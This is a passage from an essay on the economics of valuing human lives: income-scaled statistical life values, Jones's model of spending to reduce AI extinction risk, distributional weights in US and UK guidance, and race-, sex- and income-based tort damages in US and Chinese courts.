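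Viscusi and Masterman prefer an income elasticity of 1.0 for the value of a statistical life (VSL). They collected 953 estimates from 68 wage studies and regressed the logarithm of the VSL on the logarithm of income, correcting for selective publication. They estimated an elasticity of 0.5 to 0.7 in the United States and about 1.1 elsewhere, and found it was higher where the VSL was low. Using 1.0, they calculate values for 189 countries, from $45,000 in Burundi to $18.3 million in Bermuda. On these figures, a death in Bermuda counts for nearly twice as much as one in the United States and about 400 times as much as one in Burundi.

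The evidence is thinnest for the poorest countries, where the formula adjusts the US value most. Only 190 of the 953 estimates come from outside the United States. They cover 13 countries, and the poorest of these are India and Pakistan, each with an income above $1,400 per head. The regression also gives each article its own baseline, so the elasticity mostly reflects income differences between samples in the same article. Those differences may not show how the VSL varies between countries as far apart in income as the United States and Burundi. For the average low-income country, the VSL is $931,000 at the US elasticity of about 0.5, $107,000 at 1.0 and only about $1,000 at 2.0, an elasticity that the results suggest for the bottom of the distribution. That last figure is less than two years' income, which is implausibly low as the value people place on their own lives.

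To deal with this, guidelines that Robinson, Hammitt and O'Keeffe published in 2019 for low- and middle-income countries recommend testing three VSLs where no good local study exists. The first is 160 times income per head, the second is 100 times, and the third scales the US figure to local income with an elasticity of 1.5. The third has a floor of 20 times income per head, since a person's VSL should exceed what they can expect to earn or consume in the rest of their life. For the Kenyan income above, the three values are about $214,000, $134,000 and $36,000.

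These methods suit the purpose economists built them for. A Kenyan ministry with a Kenyan budget needs to know what Kenyans would give up for safety. The American figure of $9.6 million would mislead it badly, because that is the yearly income of about 7,200 Kenyans. Viscusi and Masterman likewise conclude that efficient safety rules will be stricter in richer countries.

The EPA used the same method in its 2023 estimates of the social cost of greenhouse gases, which is the damage that one more ton of emissions does worldwide. To value deaths abroad, the agency scaled its US figure in proportion to each country's income (an elasticity of 1). At the incomes above, a death in Kenya would count for about a fortieth of a death in Ohio. Because the values rise as countries grow richer, the method meets Meyer's technical objection but not the objection of the governments in Geneva. The EPA's worry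 about seeming to support unequal protection thus extended to Americans, who share the benefits of American emissions, but not to foreigners, who mostly don't share those benefits.

### Jones on spending against extinction

Existential risk from AI is the risk that AI causes human extinction or something comparable. Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, applies the value of a statistical life (VSL) to this risk. With a VSL of $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American (1% × $10 million), which is more than a year's GDP per person, about $85,000. Jones calculates that spending 5 to 10% of income every year to avoid the disaster could be justified if it would strike once in the next 10 to 20 years.

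The value of a statistical life (VSL) applies only to small changes in risk, and a 1% risk is about a hundred times the yearly risk in the wage studies used to estimate it. Jones therefore builds a model in which each remaining dollar becomes more valuable as people spend more on safety.

One representative person has income y and divides it between consumption c and spending on safety x. At the end of a period of several years, extinction occurs with probability δ(x), which falls as x rises. The person chooses x to maximise

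u(c) + (1 − δ(x))·β·V

where u(c) is the utility of consumption now, V is the utility of the rest of their life and β discounts the future. At the best choice, the last dollar spent on safety does as much good as the last dollar consumed. If s is the share of income that goes to safety, this condition becomes

s/(1 − s) = (elasticity of the risk with respect to spending) × δ × (value of remaining life ÷ yearly consumption)

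The elasticity is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones thinks 0.01 is a cautious guess. With a 1% risk and a VSL of 180 times yearly consumption, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, so the person should spend 1.8% of income.

The full calculation supports spending much more, 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. Its baseline assumes that the risk over ten years is 1% if nobody spends anything, that money can remove at most half of this risk, and that a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Halving either the risk or the VSL reduces the share to 8.3%, and moving the danger 20 years away reduces it to 10.2%. These figures count only people now alive. If the person also cares about future people equal in number to the present population, the share rises to 29.5%.

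Under other assumptions the best amount is zero. Jones shows that this happens, approximately, when

(share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove) × (years) × (value of avoiding all the removable risk, in years of GDP) < 1

At the baseline, the left-hand side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If money could remove only a tenth of the risk instead of half, the left-hand side would be 0.6, and the person should spend nothing. Jones ran 10 million simulations with the risk anywhere from 0 to 2%, the VSL from $5 million to $15 million, and similarly wide ranges for the other inputs. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP but was zero in a third of the runs. When the risk could be as high as 10%, the average was 20.7%, and optimal spending was still zero in about one run in eight.

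The value of a statistical life (VSL) is the best-measured number in this model. Nobody has measured how much AI risk a dollar removes, and the model's averages depend on the ranges Jones chose for that effect. Covid-19 had a death rate of about 0.3% and cost the United States nearly 4% of GDP in lost activity, which shows that a country can bear a cost of this size. Jones accepts that there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount.

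### Each nation for its own citizens

Jones models a single representative person, without governments or other countries. *Existential AI risk*, Chevalier's (2025) published discussion of Jones's paper, extends the model so that each national government spends on behalf of its own citizens in proportion to its country's GDP.

If the VSL is proportional to income, avoiding a given risk of death is worth the same share of income in every country. In the earlier figures, the VSL is 172 years' income in both the United States and Kenya, so avoiding a 1% risk is worth 1.72 years' income, or about 17% of income a year for ten years. That is $9,600 a year for each American and $230 for each Kenyan. The shares are equal only because a proportional VSL has an income elasticity of 1. At an elasticity of 1.5, a Kenyan would give up less than 3% of income a year for the same protection.

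Equal shares of GDP would make sense if all countries paid into one fund. A small economy acting alone has almost no reason to pay, because the reduction in risk depends on how many dollars it spends, not on what share of its GDP they represent. Under Jones's baseline assumptions, a country with a fifth of US GDP would remove about 13% of the removable risk by spending a full year's GDP, while the US would remove half by doing the same. The test above gives 0.13 × 10 × 0.6, or about 0.8, so this country should spend nothing on its own. Kenya's economy is much smaller still, so the same conclusion applies, even though Kenyans may value their lives at just as many years' income as Americans do.

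Chevalier uses asteroids to show how much nations spend on a shared danger. The United States has spent under $3 billion on tracking and deflecting them, including hitting one with a spacecraft in 2022. Chevalier guesses that this halved a yearly risk of about 2.4 in a million that an asteroid devastates the country. Over ten years, that would lower the risk to each of 340 million people by 1.2 in 100,000 and avert about 4,100 expected deaths. The spending therefore implies a value of around $0.75 million per American life, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones's method would use for the same horizon. Europe has about half the income per head and spends about half as much per person, so it falls short of what Jones's method would imply by a similar proportion. Other countries spend almost nothing.

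The calculation is rough, and Chevalier lists several reasons why the true figure could be higher. A factor of ten is still hard to dismiss, especially since a 2023 Pew survey found only 9% of American adults opposed to asteroid defence. Jones has to assume that people regard extinction as the sum of the individual deaths, and perhaps they don't. Or perhaps voters can't judge whether their government is spending enough on a small probability. That would be a worse problem for AI, because experts disagree about the probability.

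Free riding may also be worse for AI than for asteroids, because countries can profit from activities that increase AI risk. If the United States slowed its AI companies down, other countries could gain by speeding theirs up, and Chevalier expects the temptation to be greatest where people most need the income.

### A risk that one country's developers impose

Asking everyone to pay the same share of their income would be a reasonable way to fund protection from a natural asteroid, but AI risk is created by people. If American companies create a 1% risk of extinction, the calculation above has each Kenyan giving up $230 a year for protection from somebody else's product. That figure is a fair measure of what safety is worth to Kenyans given what they have. It doesn't follow that Kenyans should pay it, or that a developer may treat it as the full cost of endangering them.

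Leaving foreigners out makes a larger difference than scaling their VSL to income. Suppose a safety measure would cut the risk of extinction by one in a million. With 8 billion people alive, it would avert 8,000 expected deaths, 340 of them American. At $10 million each, averting the American deaths is worth $3.4 billion. Adding everyone else at an average VSL of $2 million brings the total to $18.7 billion, and using $10 million for everyone brings it to $80 billion. A measure that costs $10 billion would therefore fail a cost-benefit test if the developer counted only Americans, but pass if it counted everyone, even with foreign lives valued at a fifth as much. If everyone is counted, scaling VSL to income changes the result only for measures that cost between $18.7 billion and $80 billion.

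Nobody can be protected from extinction separately, so a low value for Kenyan lives also reduces the protection that Americans get. The harm from smaller disasters can be shifted between countries. A company that valued risks to life by national income would have reason to test its models most thoroughly in the languages of rich countries, and to try out new products first in countries where it assigned deaths a lower value. Income scaling would then shift risk onto Kenyans, just as a VSL based on neighbours' income shifts risk onto poor people who live beside a factory.

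One argument for valuing lives by income is that caution may deprive poor people of benefits. Suppose that releasing a medical model a year earlier would bring each Kenyan $500 in better health and income, along with an extra 1-in-1,000 risk of death. At Kenya's VSL of $231,000, that risk is valued at $231 per person, so early release would leave them better off. At the American VSL, the same risk is valued at $9,631, far more than the benefit. A developer that insisted on the American figure would deny Kenyans a trade they might well want. But this argument holds only if Kenyans receive the $500. If the money goes to shareholders in California, Kenyans bear the risk and receive nothing, and using their low VSL only gives the harm to them less weight.

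### Limits on risk instead of prices

Koessler and colleagues consider how AI developers might cap risk, as many safety regulators do, instead of pricing lives. If a UK nuclear plant exposes a member of the public to a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000, that risk is unacceptable. A risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between the two, the operator must reduce the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. Other standards could require the best available technology or the consent of the people affected.

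A limit on each person's risk gives a Kenyan the same protection as an American, without weighing the value of one life against the other. It would also be demanding, because Jones's baseline AI risk of 1% over ten years is about 1 in 1,000 a year, ten times the level that British regulators call unacceptable from a nuclear plant. If that estimate were right and the same limit applied to AI, the risk would be unacceptable no matter how much it cost to reduce.

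Income can still affect the limit through the method used to set it. Some regulators base the limit on risks that people already accept, such as driving. Poor people accept greater risks partly because they can't afford safer cars and roads, so a limit based on their habits would be looser. Maritime regulators compare risk with benefit, and estimate the benefit from company revenues. Koessler and colleagues object that for AI, revenue would miss benefits such as scientific advances. Using revenue would also count a product as more beneficial when its customers are rich. And when an operator has to weigh further safety against its cost, as in the middle band of the nuclear rules, someone has to put a value on the deaths avoided.

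Existing limits on large disasters are also hard to apply to AI. The acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. The Dutch nuclear rule becomes much stricter as the death toll rises. For a disaster that killed everyone in the world, it would permit a yearly probability of about 1.6 in 10^23, and no developer could show that its risk was that low. Koessler and colleagues think current estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to be the only basis for deciding whether to release a model. They would use a limit on risk mainly to help choose capability thresholds, the abilities at which a model needs extra safeguards, because developers can test for those abilities.

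They also argue that the limit should cover harm anywhere in the world, because companies offer their models worldwide. They say regulators have more legitimacy than companies to set the limit, because the companies' risks fall on other people. This second argument applies to national regulators too, since an American agency that accepts a risk on behalf of Kenyans is not accountable to them.

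## Counting a poor person's dollar for more

Poor people are willing to pay less for safety partly because they need their money more for other things. Economists can correct for this while still using willingness to pay to measure what people want. They multiply each person's benefits and costs by a distributional weight, so that a dollar counts for more when a poorer person gains or loses it. Whether everyone's life then has the same value depends on two elasticities, which the US government briefly assumed to be equal.

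### The weight and the weighted value of a life

The usual weight is

weight = (average income ÷ own income)^η

Here η (eta) is roughly the percentage by which an extra dollar's value to a person falls when their income rises by 1%. If η is zero, every dollar counts the same, as in ordinary benefit-cost analysis. If η is 1, a dollar counts twice as much for someone on half the average income as for someone on the average income.

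Write ε for the income elasticity of the value of a statistical life (VSL), the e of the earlier formulas, and V for the VSL of a person on the average income. Then

own VSL = V × (own income ÷ average income)^ε

Multiplying this by the weight gives

weighted VSL = V × (own income ÷ average income)^(ε − η)

If ε and η are equal, the exponent is zero and everyone's life has the value V. If η is larger, poorer people's lives count for more. If ε is larger, richer people's lives still count for more, though by less than they would without weights.

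Take two people with incomes of $20,000 and $80,000, in a country where the average is $40,000 and V is $10 million:

| ε | η | Own VSLs (poorer, richer) | Weights (poorer, richer) | Weighted VSLs (poorer, richer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | $5 million, $20 million | 1, 1 | $5 million, $20 million |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | $5 million, $20 million | 2, 0.5 | $10 million, $10 million |
| 1.0 | 1.4 | $5 million, $20 million | 2.6, 0.38 | $13.2 million, $7.6 million |
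| 0.6 | 1.4 | $6.6 million, $15.2 million | 2.6, 0.38 | $17.4 million, $5.7 million |
| 1.5 | 1.0 | $3.5 million, $28.3 million | 2, 0.5 | $7.1 million, $14.1 million |

The weights apply to costs as well as benefits. When the same person pays and benefits, the weight multiplies both sides and cancels out, so the result depends on whether that person values the benefit more than its cost. A uniform VSL doesn't have this property, and *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Distributional Weights* argues that a uniform VSL has no theoretical basis.

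### Using lives to measure the value of money

One way to choose η is to start from the equality of lives. Somanathan, in *Valuing lives equally* (2006), proposes two axioms: all lives should have equal value, and the monetary value attached to a person's life should be that person's own valuation. Together they imply weights inversely proportional to each person's VSL, which is the case where η equals ε. In the table, whenever the two VSLs are $5 million and $20 million, the poorer person's dollar would count four times as much as the richer person's.

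Farrow points out in *When All Lives Matter Equally* that US agencies already use these weights implicitly, since only a weight can reconcile their uniform VSL with evidence that the VSL rises with income. Using an elasticity of 0.5 and older US income data, Farrow calculates a weight of 2.1 for the poorest fifth of households, 1 for the middle fifth and 0.5 for the richest fifth. An analyst could apply these weights only to deaths, to other health effects as well, or to every benefit and cost. Farrow thinks weighting every benefit and cost might be most useful as a check on a standard analysis. It would also be the most consistent option, because it treats costs the same way as benefits.

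Courard-Hauri and Lauer use the same reasoning to measure how much money matters to people. They argue that if everyone values their life equally, a difference in VSL must reflect a difference in what a dollar is worth to each person. They fitted a curve to 31 estimates from wage studies and another to 42 from surveys. The surveys gave much lower VSLs, but the elasticities were almost the same, 0.73 and 0.76. On these figures, an extra dollar is worth about 2.5 times as much to an American near the income limit for food stamps ($14,088 in 2008) as to one earning $50,000.

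The method gives implausible results for very poor people. When Courard-Hauri and Lauer let the elasticity vary with income, which fits American evidence better, a dollar was worth over 100,000 times as much at an income of $1,500 as at $50,000. They attribute this to the method's reliance on willingness to pay. Someone with no money can pay nothing for safety, however much they want to live, so the method assigns them an infinite need for money. They would rather ask how much money people would accept to bear a risk, but few studies have done so.

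### The Green Book and Circular A-4

The British Treasury's Green Book, its manual for judging public spending, suggested income weights as early as 2003, with η at 1. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026) still counts distributional effects as part of a proposal's social value, and Civil Service World's *Shorter, better, fairer, stronger* welcomes its stronger guidance to use weights where relevant. But the Green Book defines social value as value to residents of the United Kingdom, so the weights don't cover a Kenyan whom a British project puts at risk.

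The Treasury also needs η to compare benefits now with benefits to a richer future population. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* cites estimates of 1.0, 1.3 and 1.5 and uses 1.0 for this comparison. The choice of η matters more when weighting benefits by income. A pound to someone on £20,000 counts for 4 times as much as a pound to someone on £80,000 if η is 1.0, about 6 times if it is 1.3, and 8 times if it is 1.5.

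The United States adopted weights much later and soon dropped them. The White House proposed them in a draft revision of Circular A-4 in April 2023. The final version that November kept them, as Xie notes in *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4*. Agencies could weight each income group's benefits and costs by the ratio of the national median income to the group's median income, raised to the power η, which was set at 1.4. If the national median is $75,000, the weight is about 6.4 for households on $20,000, 0.9 for those on $80,000 and less than 0.03 for those on $1 million.

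The draft left a serious problem in how deaths would be valued. A uniform VSL already values a reduction in a poor person's risk at more than that person would pay for it, so applying income weights as well corrects for income twice. With a uniform VSL of $10 million, the life of someone in the $20,000 household would count as $64 million and a millionaire's as about $270,000. Under the final version, agencies were not to weight deaths that they had valued at a uniform VSL. This rule assumed that the income elasticity of the VSL was also 1.4, in which case weighting each person's own VSL would produce exactly the uniform figure.

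Most American wage studies find a lower value for that elasticity, and at lower values the exemption creates a different error. Suppose ε is 1 and the VSL is $10 million at the median income, which makes it $2.7 million for the $20,000 household. The household's members would choose to buy a measure that costs them $2 million per expected death averted. But the circular would multiply their cost by 6.4, to $12.7 million, and leave the benefit at $10 million, so the measure would fail. A uniform VSL without weights can make poor people buy safety they don't want, but weighting costs and not the VSL could block measures they would choose to pay for.

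The White House rescinded the revision in February 2025 (Dudley 2025, *Ensuring Durability and Objectivity in Regulatory Analysis*) and went back to the 2003 edition, which has no such weights.

### Adding up wellbeing instead of dollars

Distributional weights are a shortcut for a more general method, the social welfare function. This is a rule for adding up people's wellbeing, and a policy is good if it raises the total. *The Social Value of Mortality Risk Reduction* (Adler, Hammitt and Treich, 2013) works out whose risk matters most under several such functions.

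The utilitarian function adds up everyone's utility. As in the earlier square-root example, it still assigns a higher value to a richer person's life, because that person has more utility to lose by dying. Utilitarian weights therefore reduce the difference in value between rich and poor people's lives but can't eliminate it.

The standard model requires ε to be larger than η, which restates Hammitt's earlier result about risk aversion in terms of the two elasticities. A pair such as ε = 1 and η = 1.4, which counts the poorer person's life for more, can't come from a single utility function of this kind. Perhaps the measured ε is too low, or perhaps an η of 1.4 is too high. A government could also choose the pair because it wants to favour the poor, but then it should defend η as a moral choice and not as a measurement of what money is worth.

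The remaining gap may be small. Ferranna, Hammitt and Robinson (2025), in *From Benefit–Cost Analysis to Social Welfare*, use a formula in which a year of healthy life on income y has utility

(y^(1 − η) − s^(1 − η)) ÷ (1 − η)

where s is the income a person needs for bare subsistence. If s is $1,000 and η is 1.4, a year on $80,000 is worth only 18% more than a year on $20,000. The gap disappears if people have enough life insurance that an extra dollar is worth the same to their heirs as to themselves. Adler and colleagues consider that assumption reasonable, though it suits a parent with a mortgage better than a single person who has no reason to insure.

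Prioritarian functions go further and give extra weight to gains for people who are worse off. They apply a function g, which rises more and more slowly, to each person's utility, then add up the results. Adler and colleagues distinguish two versions. The ex ante version applies g to each person's expected utility, so it favours people with poor prospects. The ex post version applies g to each person's utility in each possible outcome, then averages over the outcomes.

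The choice between them can change whose life counts for more. Take two people with wealth of $20,000 and $80,000, the same small risk of death and no heirs, and let utility be the square root of wealth as in the earlier examples. The same reduction in risk then has these relative values:

| Method | Function g | Whose risk reduction counts for more |
|---|---|---|
| Unweighted benefit-cost analysis | none | The richer person's, 4 times |
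| Utilitarian | none | The richer person's, 2 times |
| Ex post prioritarian | square root | The richer person's, 1.4 times |
| Ex ante prioritarian | logarithm | Neither |
| Ex ante prioritarian | −1/x | The poorer person's, 2 times |

When neither person has heirs, the ex post version always favours the richer person, because death leaves both at zero and the richer one is better off if they survive. So a designer who gives priority to the worse off does not necessarily favour the poor.

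The ex ante version also favours people who are already in danger. With the logarithm, a given reduction in risk counts twice as much for someone who has a 50% chance of dying as for someone who is almost sure to live. The utilitarian and simple ex post versions ignore this difference in starting risk. In a hospital, where patients' risks vary widely, the difference could matter more than income. Age matters as well, and *Fair innings?* (Adler, Ferranna and colleagues, 2021) extends the comparison to whole lifetimes.

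Baker and colleagues proposed a simpler way to value lives equally, which is to divide each person's utility by the amount they would lose by dying. In dollar terms, this gives Somanathan's weights. Adler and colleagues find that it fails as a general theory. If each person's weight is fixed, swapping two people's circumstances can change the total even though society as a whole looks the same. If analysts recalculate the weights for each policy and nobody has heirs, the total is just the expected number of survivors, so making everyone richer adds nothing to it. Fixed weights are still a good approximation for a safety rule that barely changes anyone's income.

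### Objections to weighting

Economists disagreed about the American weights. All the past presidents of the Society for Benefit-Cost Analysis signed a letter opposing them. *Advice on guidance peer review of draft Circular A-4 regulatory analysis* recommends that agencies base their main estimates on market values and report weighted figures only as a supplement, because a single weighted total can hide how much efficiency a policy gives up. The Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, supported the revision and argued that ordinary analysis makes a plain empirical mistake by ignoring that a dollar is worth less to someone with a higher income.

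Critics object that nobody knows the value of η. The White House cited six lines of evidence for 1.4, but other researchers could not reproduce the figure from them. This uncertainty is a good reason to report results for several values of η, but not to leave the weights out. Leaving them out amounts to setting η to zero, which implies that a dollar matters as much to a millionaire as to a cleaner, and hardly anyone believes that.

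Even the claim that unweighted analysis measures pure efficiency depends on using dollars as the unit. Suppose a policy takes $100 from the richer person in the first table and gives the poorer person safety worth $50 to them. Measured in dollars, the policy has a net loss of $50. But measured in risk, it has a net gain, because at their own VSLs of $20 million and $5 million, the richer person loses the equivalent of a risk reduction of 5 in a million, while the poorer person gains a reduction of 10 in a million.

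The more serious objection is that cash transfers would help poor people at a lower cost. With ε and η both at 1, a weighted analysis would approve taking almost $4 from the person on $80,000 to give the person on $20,000 a benefit they value at $1. Both would prefer that the richer person pay the poorer one $2 in cash. The economist Arnold Harberger concluded in 1978 that weights should never exceed the cost of redistributing a dollar through transfers. If the government can get $1 to a poor person at a cost of $1.50 to taxpayers, it should not approve a rule that spends $3 to do the same. The cost of a transfer should include any work that people give up because of the tax, although redistribution through regulation can also discourage work.

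Courard-Hauri and Lauer reply that governments rarely pair an individual policy with a transfer, and they cite the economist Robert Brent's point that Harberger's rule assumes the tax system is already as good as it can be. Harberger's limit makes sense for a finance ministry, which can make such transfers, but it is less relevant to a hospital's triage software or a car's route planner, which can't compensate anyone.

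Weighting also takes more information, because analysts need to know who gains and who pays. Ferranna and colleagues note that analysts have rarely looked at who pays. They also warn that an analyst who starts with a uniform VSL must adjust it to each group's income before applying weights, or they will repeat the draft circular's double correction. To handle the moral disagreement, they propose calculating both utilitarian and prioritarian weights and letting policymakers choose. Surveys would not settle the choice, because people disagree about redistribution, and their views depend on what is being distributed and who seems to deserve it.

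An AI system that makes thousands of decisions a day can't refer each one to a policymaker, so someone has to choose the weights in advance. Setting η equal to ε is practical because the system can then use one value for everyone's life, and needs to know people's incomes only when it decides who will bear a cost.

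## Damages that follow lost earnings

When someone carelessly kills a worker in the United States, much of what they owe the family is the pay the worker would have earned, so killing a surgeon costs more than killing a cleaner. Courts look at income because they are trying to replace money the family has lost, and it makes sense for that purpose. It becomes a problem when a company, or software it has set to minimise costs, uses expected damages to decide whom to protect.

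### How a court adds up a death

Lost-earnings damages are the part of a court award that replaces the income a dead or injured person would have earned. Each side usually hires a forensic economist, an economist who testifies about financial losses. Avraham (2015), in *Is Race- and Sex-Based Targeting Efficient?*, and Ayotitla and Pesek (2023), in *Valuing the Lives of Plaintiffs of Color in Tort Law*, describe the usual steps:

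1. The economist estimates yearly earnings. An adult with a steady job has an earnings record. For a child or a student, the economist predicts how far they would have gone in school and looks up the pay in government wage tables.
2. A second table gives the working-life expectancy, which is the number of years the person would probably have spent in the workforce.
3. The economist allows for future pay rises, then discounts the total to the present, because the family can invest a lump sum and earn interest on it.
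4. If the victim died, the economist subtracts what they would have spent on themselves and adds the value of their housework. If the victim survived, the court adds medical costs for the rest of their life, using a table of life expectancy.
5. The jury adds separate sums for pain or for the family's loss of companionship. No wage table governs these.

If a family loses E dollars a year for N years, the lump sum is

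E × [1 − (1 + d)^−N] ÷ d

where d is the net discount rate, roughly the interest rate minus the growth in wages. The consultancy J.S. Held's *How Has Civil Code 3361 Impacted Economic Damages* uses 1.5% in its examples. At that rate, $50,000 a year for 30 years is worth about $1.2 million today. If the victim was a four-year-old who would have started work at 22, the same earnings are worth only about $920,000, because they begin 18 years later.

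Damages for pain and lost companionship could make awards depend less on income, but some states limit them. In 1975 California capped them at $250,000 in medical malpractice cases, a limit it has since raised. Suppose a jury values lost companionship at $1 million for each of two families, one of which has lost $25,000 a year and the other $200,000. A $250,000 cap would reduce the first family's total by nearly half and the second's by about 13%. New York's wrongful death law compensates families for financial losses but not for grief. Governor Kathy Hochul has refused four times to sign a bill that would change this, most recently in 2025, according to the IADC's *Civil Justice Response Committee Newsletter* (2026), which takes the side of defence lawyers. Gilboa argues in *The Color of Pain* that juries systematically award Black plaintiffs less for pain.

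### Tables by race and sex

Awards can still differ for two people with the same job and pay. PropertyCasualty360, an insurance trade publication, gives the example of a 30-year-old fast-food manager who earns $60,000 a year and is killed by a drunk driver. The estimated lost earnings are $2,069,865 if the manager is a white man and $1,666,297 if he is a Black man. The whole difference comes from tables in which Black men die younger and work fewer years.

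The gap can be wider for people with no earnings record, because the economist then also takes the wage from a table. For people under 25 with a bachelor's degree, a comparison prepared for Oregon's legislature projects lost income of $2.28 million for a white man, $1.72 million for a Black man, $1.39 million for a white woman and $1.24 million for a Black woman. These projections differ more by sex than by race.

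Life tables increase women's awards for medical costs, because women live longer. Avraham compares three one-year-olds who each need $2,000 of care a year. Under the 2008 tables, a Black boy would receive $11,000 less than a white boy, and a white girl would receive $9,600 more than the white boy.

These adjustments are routine. *California Bars the Calculation of Tort Damages Based on Race, Gender and Ethnicity* (Engstrom and Rabin, 2019) cites a 2009 survey of forensic economists in which 44% said they would take account of race when projecting an injured child's wages, and 92% said they would take account of sex. Lawyers seldom object. In *United States v. Bedonie* (2004), a federal court had to decide how much a drunk driver owed for killing Brian Johnson, a young Native American man. The court's own expert estimated the lost income at $433,562, assuming Johnson would have earned 58%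 of the average for a high school graduate. When the judge asked for an estimate that ignored race and sex, the figure rose to $744,442. The expert had done thousands of these analyses, and nobody had ever asked him to ignore race and sex in a wrongful death case.

Economists who defend the tables say that more specific estimates are more accurate. The legal scholar Martha Chamallas replies that economists choose which facts about a person to use. She points out that Baptists earn less than Catholics on average, yet nobody reduces an award because the victim was a Baptist.

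### Two rulings in New York

Jack Weinstein, a federal judge in New York, rejected such tables in two cases. The first, *McMillan v. City of New York* (2008), followed a 2003 Staten Island ferry crash that left James McMillan quadriplegic. The city was at fault, and much of the damages depended on how long he would need care. The city submitted tables in which Black quadriplegics die sooner than white ones. According to the law student Ian Mallery, McMillan's lawyer asked the city's expert how he knew that McMillan was Black, and the expert had no acceptable answer. Weinstein used figures for quadriplegic men regardless of race.

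He gave three reasons: race is too crude a category for this kind of science, differences in lifespan between races come largely from social and economic conditions, and a court that shortens someone's expected life because of their race violates the US Constitution. The second reason protects plaintiffs less than it seems to, because if poverty explains why some people die younger, a defendant could offer a table sorted by income instead, and poor people of every race would receive smaller awards.

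Weinstein (2015) extended the ruling to education and earnings in *G.M.M. v. Kimpson*. Dust from lead paint in a Brooklyn apartment had poisoned a baby, and the jury had to decide what he would otherwise have earned. The landlord's lawyer pointed out that only about 7% of Hispanic men earned a master's degree. Weinstein stopped him and told the jury to consider the child's own circumstances, such as his mother's degree and the kind of family he came from.

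This helped the boy, whose mother had a master's degree and whose father had a bachelor's. Afterwards, the landlord's economist estimated the boy's losses at $2,509,542 if he would have finished college and $1,384,776 if he would have stopped at high school. The jury awarded a total of $2,005,000. A child with the same injury whose parents had left school at 16 would likely get an estimate near the lower figure, and the ruling would not clearly prevent this.

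### State laws since 2018

Oregon's *HB 4008* (2018) made projections of a person's earnings based on race or ethnicity inadmissible. It did not cover sex, even though sex made the larger difference in the comparison prepared for the legislature. California's *Senate Bill No. 41* (2019) provides that damages for lost earnings "shall not be reduced based on race, ethnicity, or gender". The State Assembly passed it by 78 votes to 0.

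According to J.S. Held, the word "reduced" leaves economists unsure what to compare with. Some use men's figures for women. Others calculate the loss both ways and let the court choose, or use an average for the whole population. An average raises women's awards but lowers men's, so a man could complain that it reduces his award because of his sex. Using the highest figure for everyone avoids that complaint, but defendants object to paying for discrimination they didn't cause. In J.S. Held's example of two children injured at birth who would both have earned bachelor's degrees, the girl's loss is over 30% smaller than the boy's. The law also covers only earnings, so its wording does not cover the table in McMillan's case, which concerned his life expectancy.

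New Jersey followed in January 2022 with *Prohibiting discrimination in calculation of certain damages* (2022), which adds gender identity and sexual orientation. It also forbids basing damages on statistical tables alone unless all parties agree. A bill in Congress, the *Fair Calculations in Civil Damages Act of 2025*, would apply a similar rule in federal courts. The House version was still in committee in June 2026, according to the legislation tracker PolicySoup.

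None of these state laws stops a court from awarding less because the victim was poor. SB 41's opening findings note that pollution from factories in low-income areas harms children of colour in particular, but its operative sentence does not mention income, education or the parents' jobs. *Damage Awards for Children* (2024) describes two hypothetical ten-year-olds on the same road, a girl from Mississippi whose parents are a maintenance worker and a nursing-home aide, and the son of a surgeon in California. After the reforms, a court can no longer count the girl's sex against her, but it can still infer from her parents that she would probably not have finished college. New Jersey's rule against relying on tables alone may encourage this inference, because a young child's family is often the only other evidence.

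Courts can use a uniform starting point for lost earnings. Mississippi's highest court ruled in 2000 that courts should presume a dead child would have earned the national average, though either side may offer evidence against this. A uniform figure is harder to justify for an adult who has earned $25,000 a year for two decades, because that lower income is what the family has lost.

### The September 11 fund

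Congress created the September 11th Victim Compensation Fund within two weeks of the attacks in 2001. Families who accepted its money gave up most rights to sue the airlines. The government appointed the lawyer Kenneth Feinberg as special master, and he had to estimate each victim's lost earnings as a court would. He then added $250,000 for the death itself and $100,000 each for a spouse and any dependants, and deducted life insurance and some other payments the family received.

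Weinstein notes that Feinberg applied the working-life expectancy of American men to every claimant, which removed part of the difference between men's and women's awards. Income still had a large effect, and awards for a death ranged from $250,000 to about $7.1 million.

In *What Is Life Worth?* (2005), Feinberg concluded that any future fund of this kind should pay every family the same. Families had taken the awards as a judgment on the person they had lost, and a firefighter's widow asked him why she should get less than a banker's widow. When he ran a private fund after the 2007 shootings at Virginia Tech, he paid the same amount for each person killed.

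Equal payments make more sense for a fund financed by taxpayers or donors than for a lawsuit. The contributors had harmed nobody, so they had no duty to replace each family's lost income, and people who give money to mourn the dead have good reason not to rank them. But a sum that supports one family for decades may not cover another's mortgage. Feinberg's conclusion also applies only to money paid after a death, not to spending that could prevent one.

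### Urban and rural deaths in China

China's courts went wrong in a different way, by largely ignoring what victims earned and basing payments on where they were registered. Under rules that the Supreme People's Court issued in 2003, the payment for a death was 20 years of average local income, with fewer years for victims over 60. Courts used the urban average for registered city residents and the much lower rural average for everyone else. At the 2021 national averages, the payment would be about 950,000 yuan for a registered city resident and 380,000 yuan for anyone else.

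The rule, which critics summed up as "same life, different price", became notorious after a truck killed three schoolgirls in Chongqing in December 2005. The families of two were offered over 200,000 yuan each. The parents of the third, He Yuan, were offered roughly a quarter of that because they were registered as rural, although they had lived in the city for years.

A 2009 law allowed courts to pay the same amount for everyone killed in a single accident, but did not require it. The Supreme People's Court later ordered pilots of a common standard, and from May 2022 it applied the urban average to all victims. This raised the lower group to the higher group's level, as economists do when they apply men's figures to women in California. The amount still depends on the province, so a death in Shanghai brings roughly twice as much as one in a poor province such as Gansu.

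The Chinese formula is a poor measure of an individual family's loss, because it gives the same payment for a street sweeper in Shanghai as for a banker there. But it shows that a legal system can handle a great many deaths without considering what each victim earned. It also shows that averages can hide a ranking between groups. A designer who replaced individual incomes with the average for a postcode would repeat the old Chinese rule.

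### Two factories

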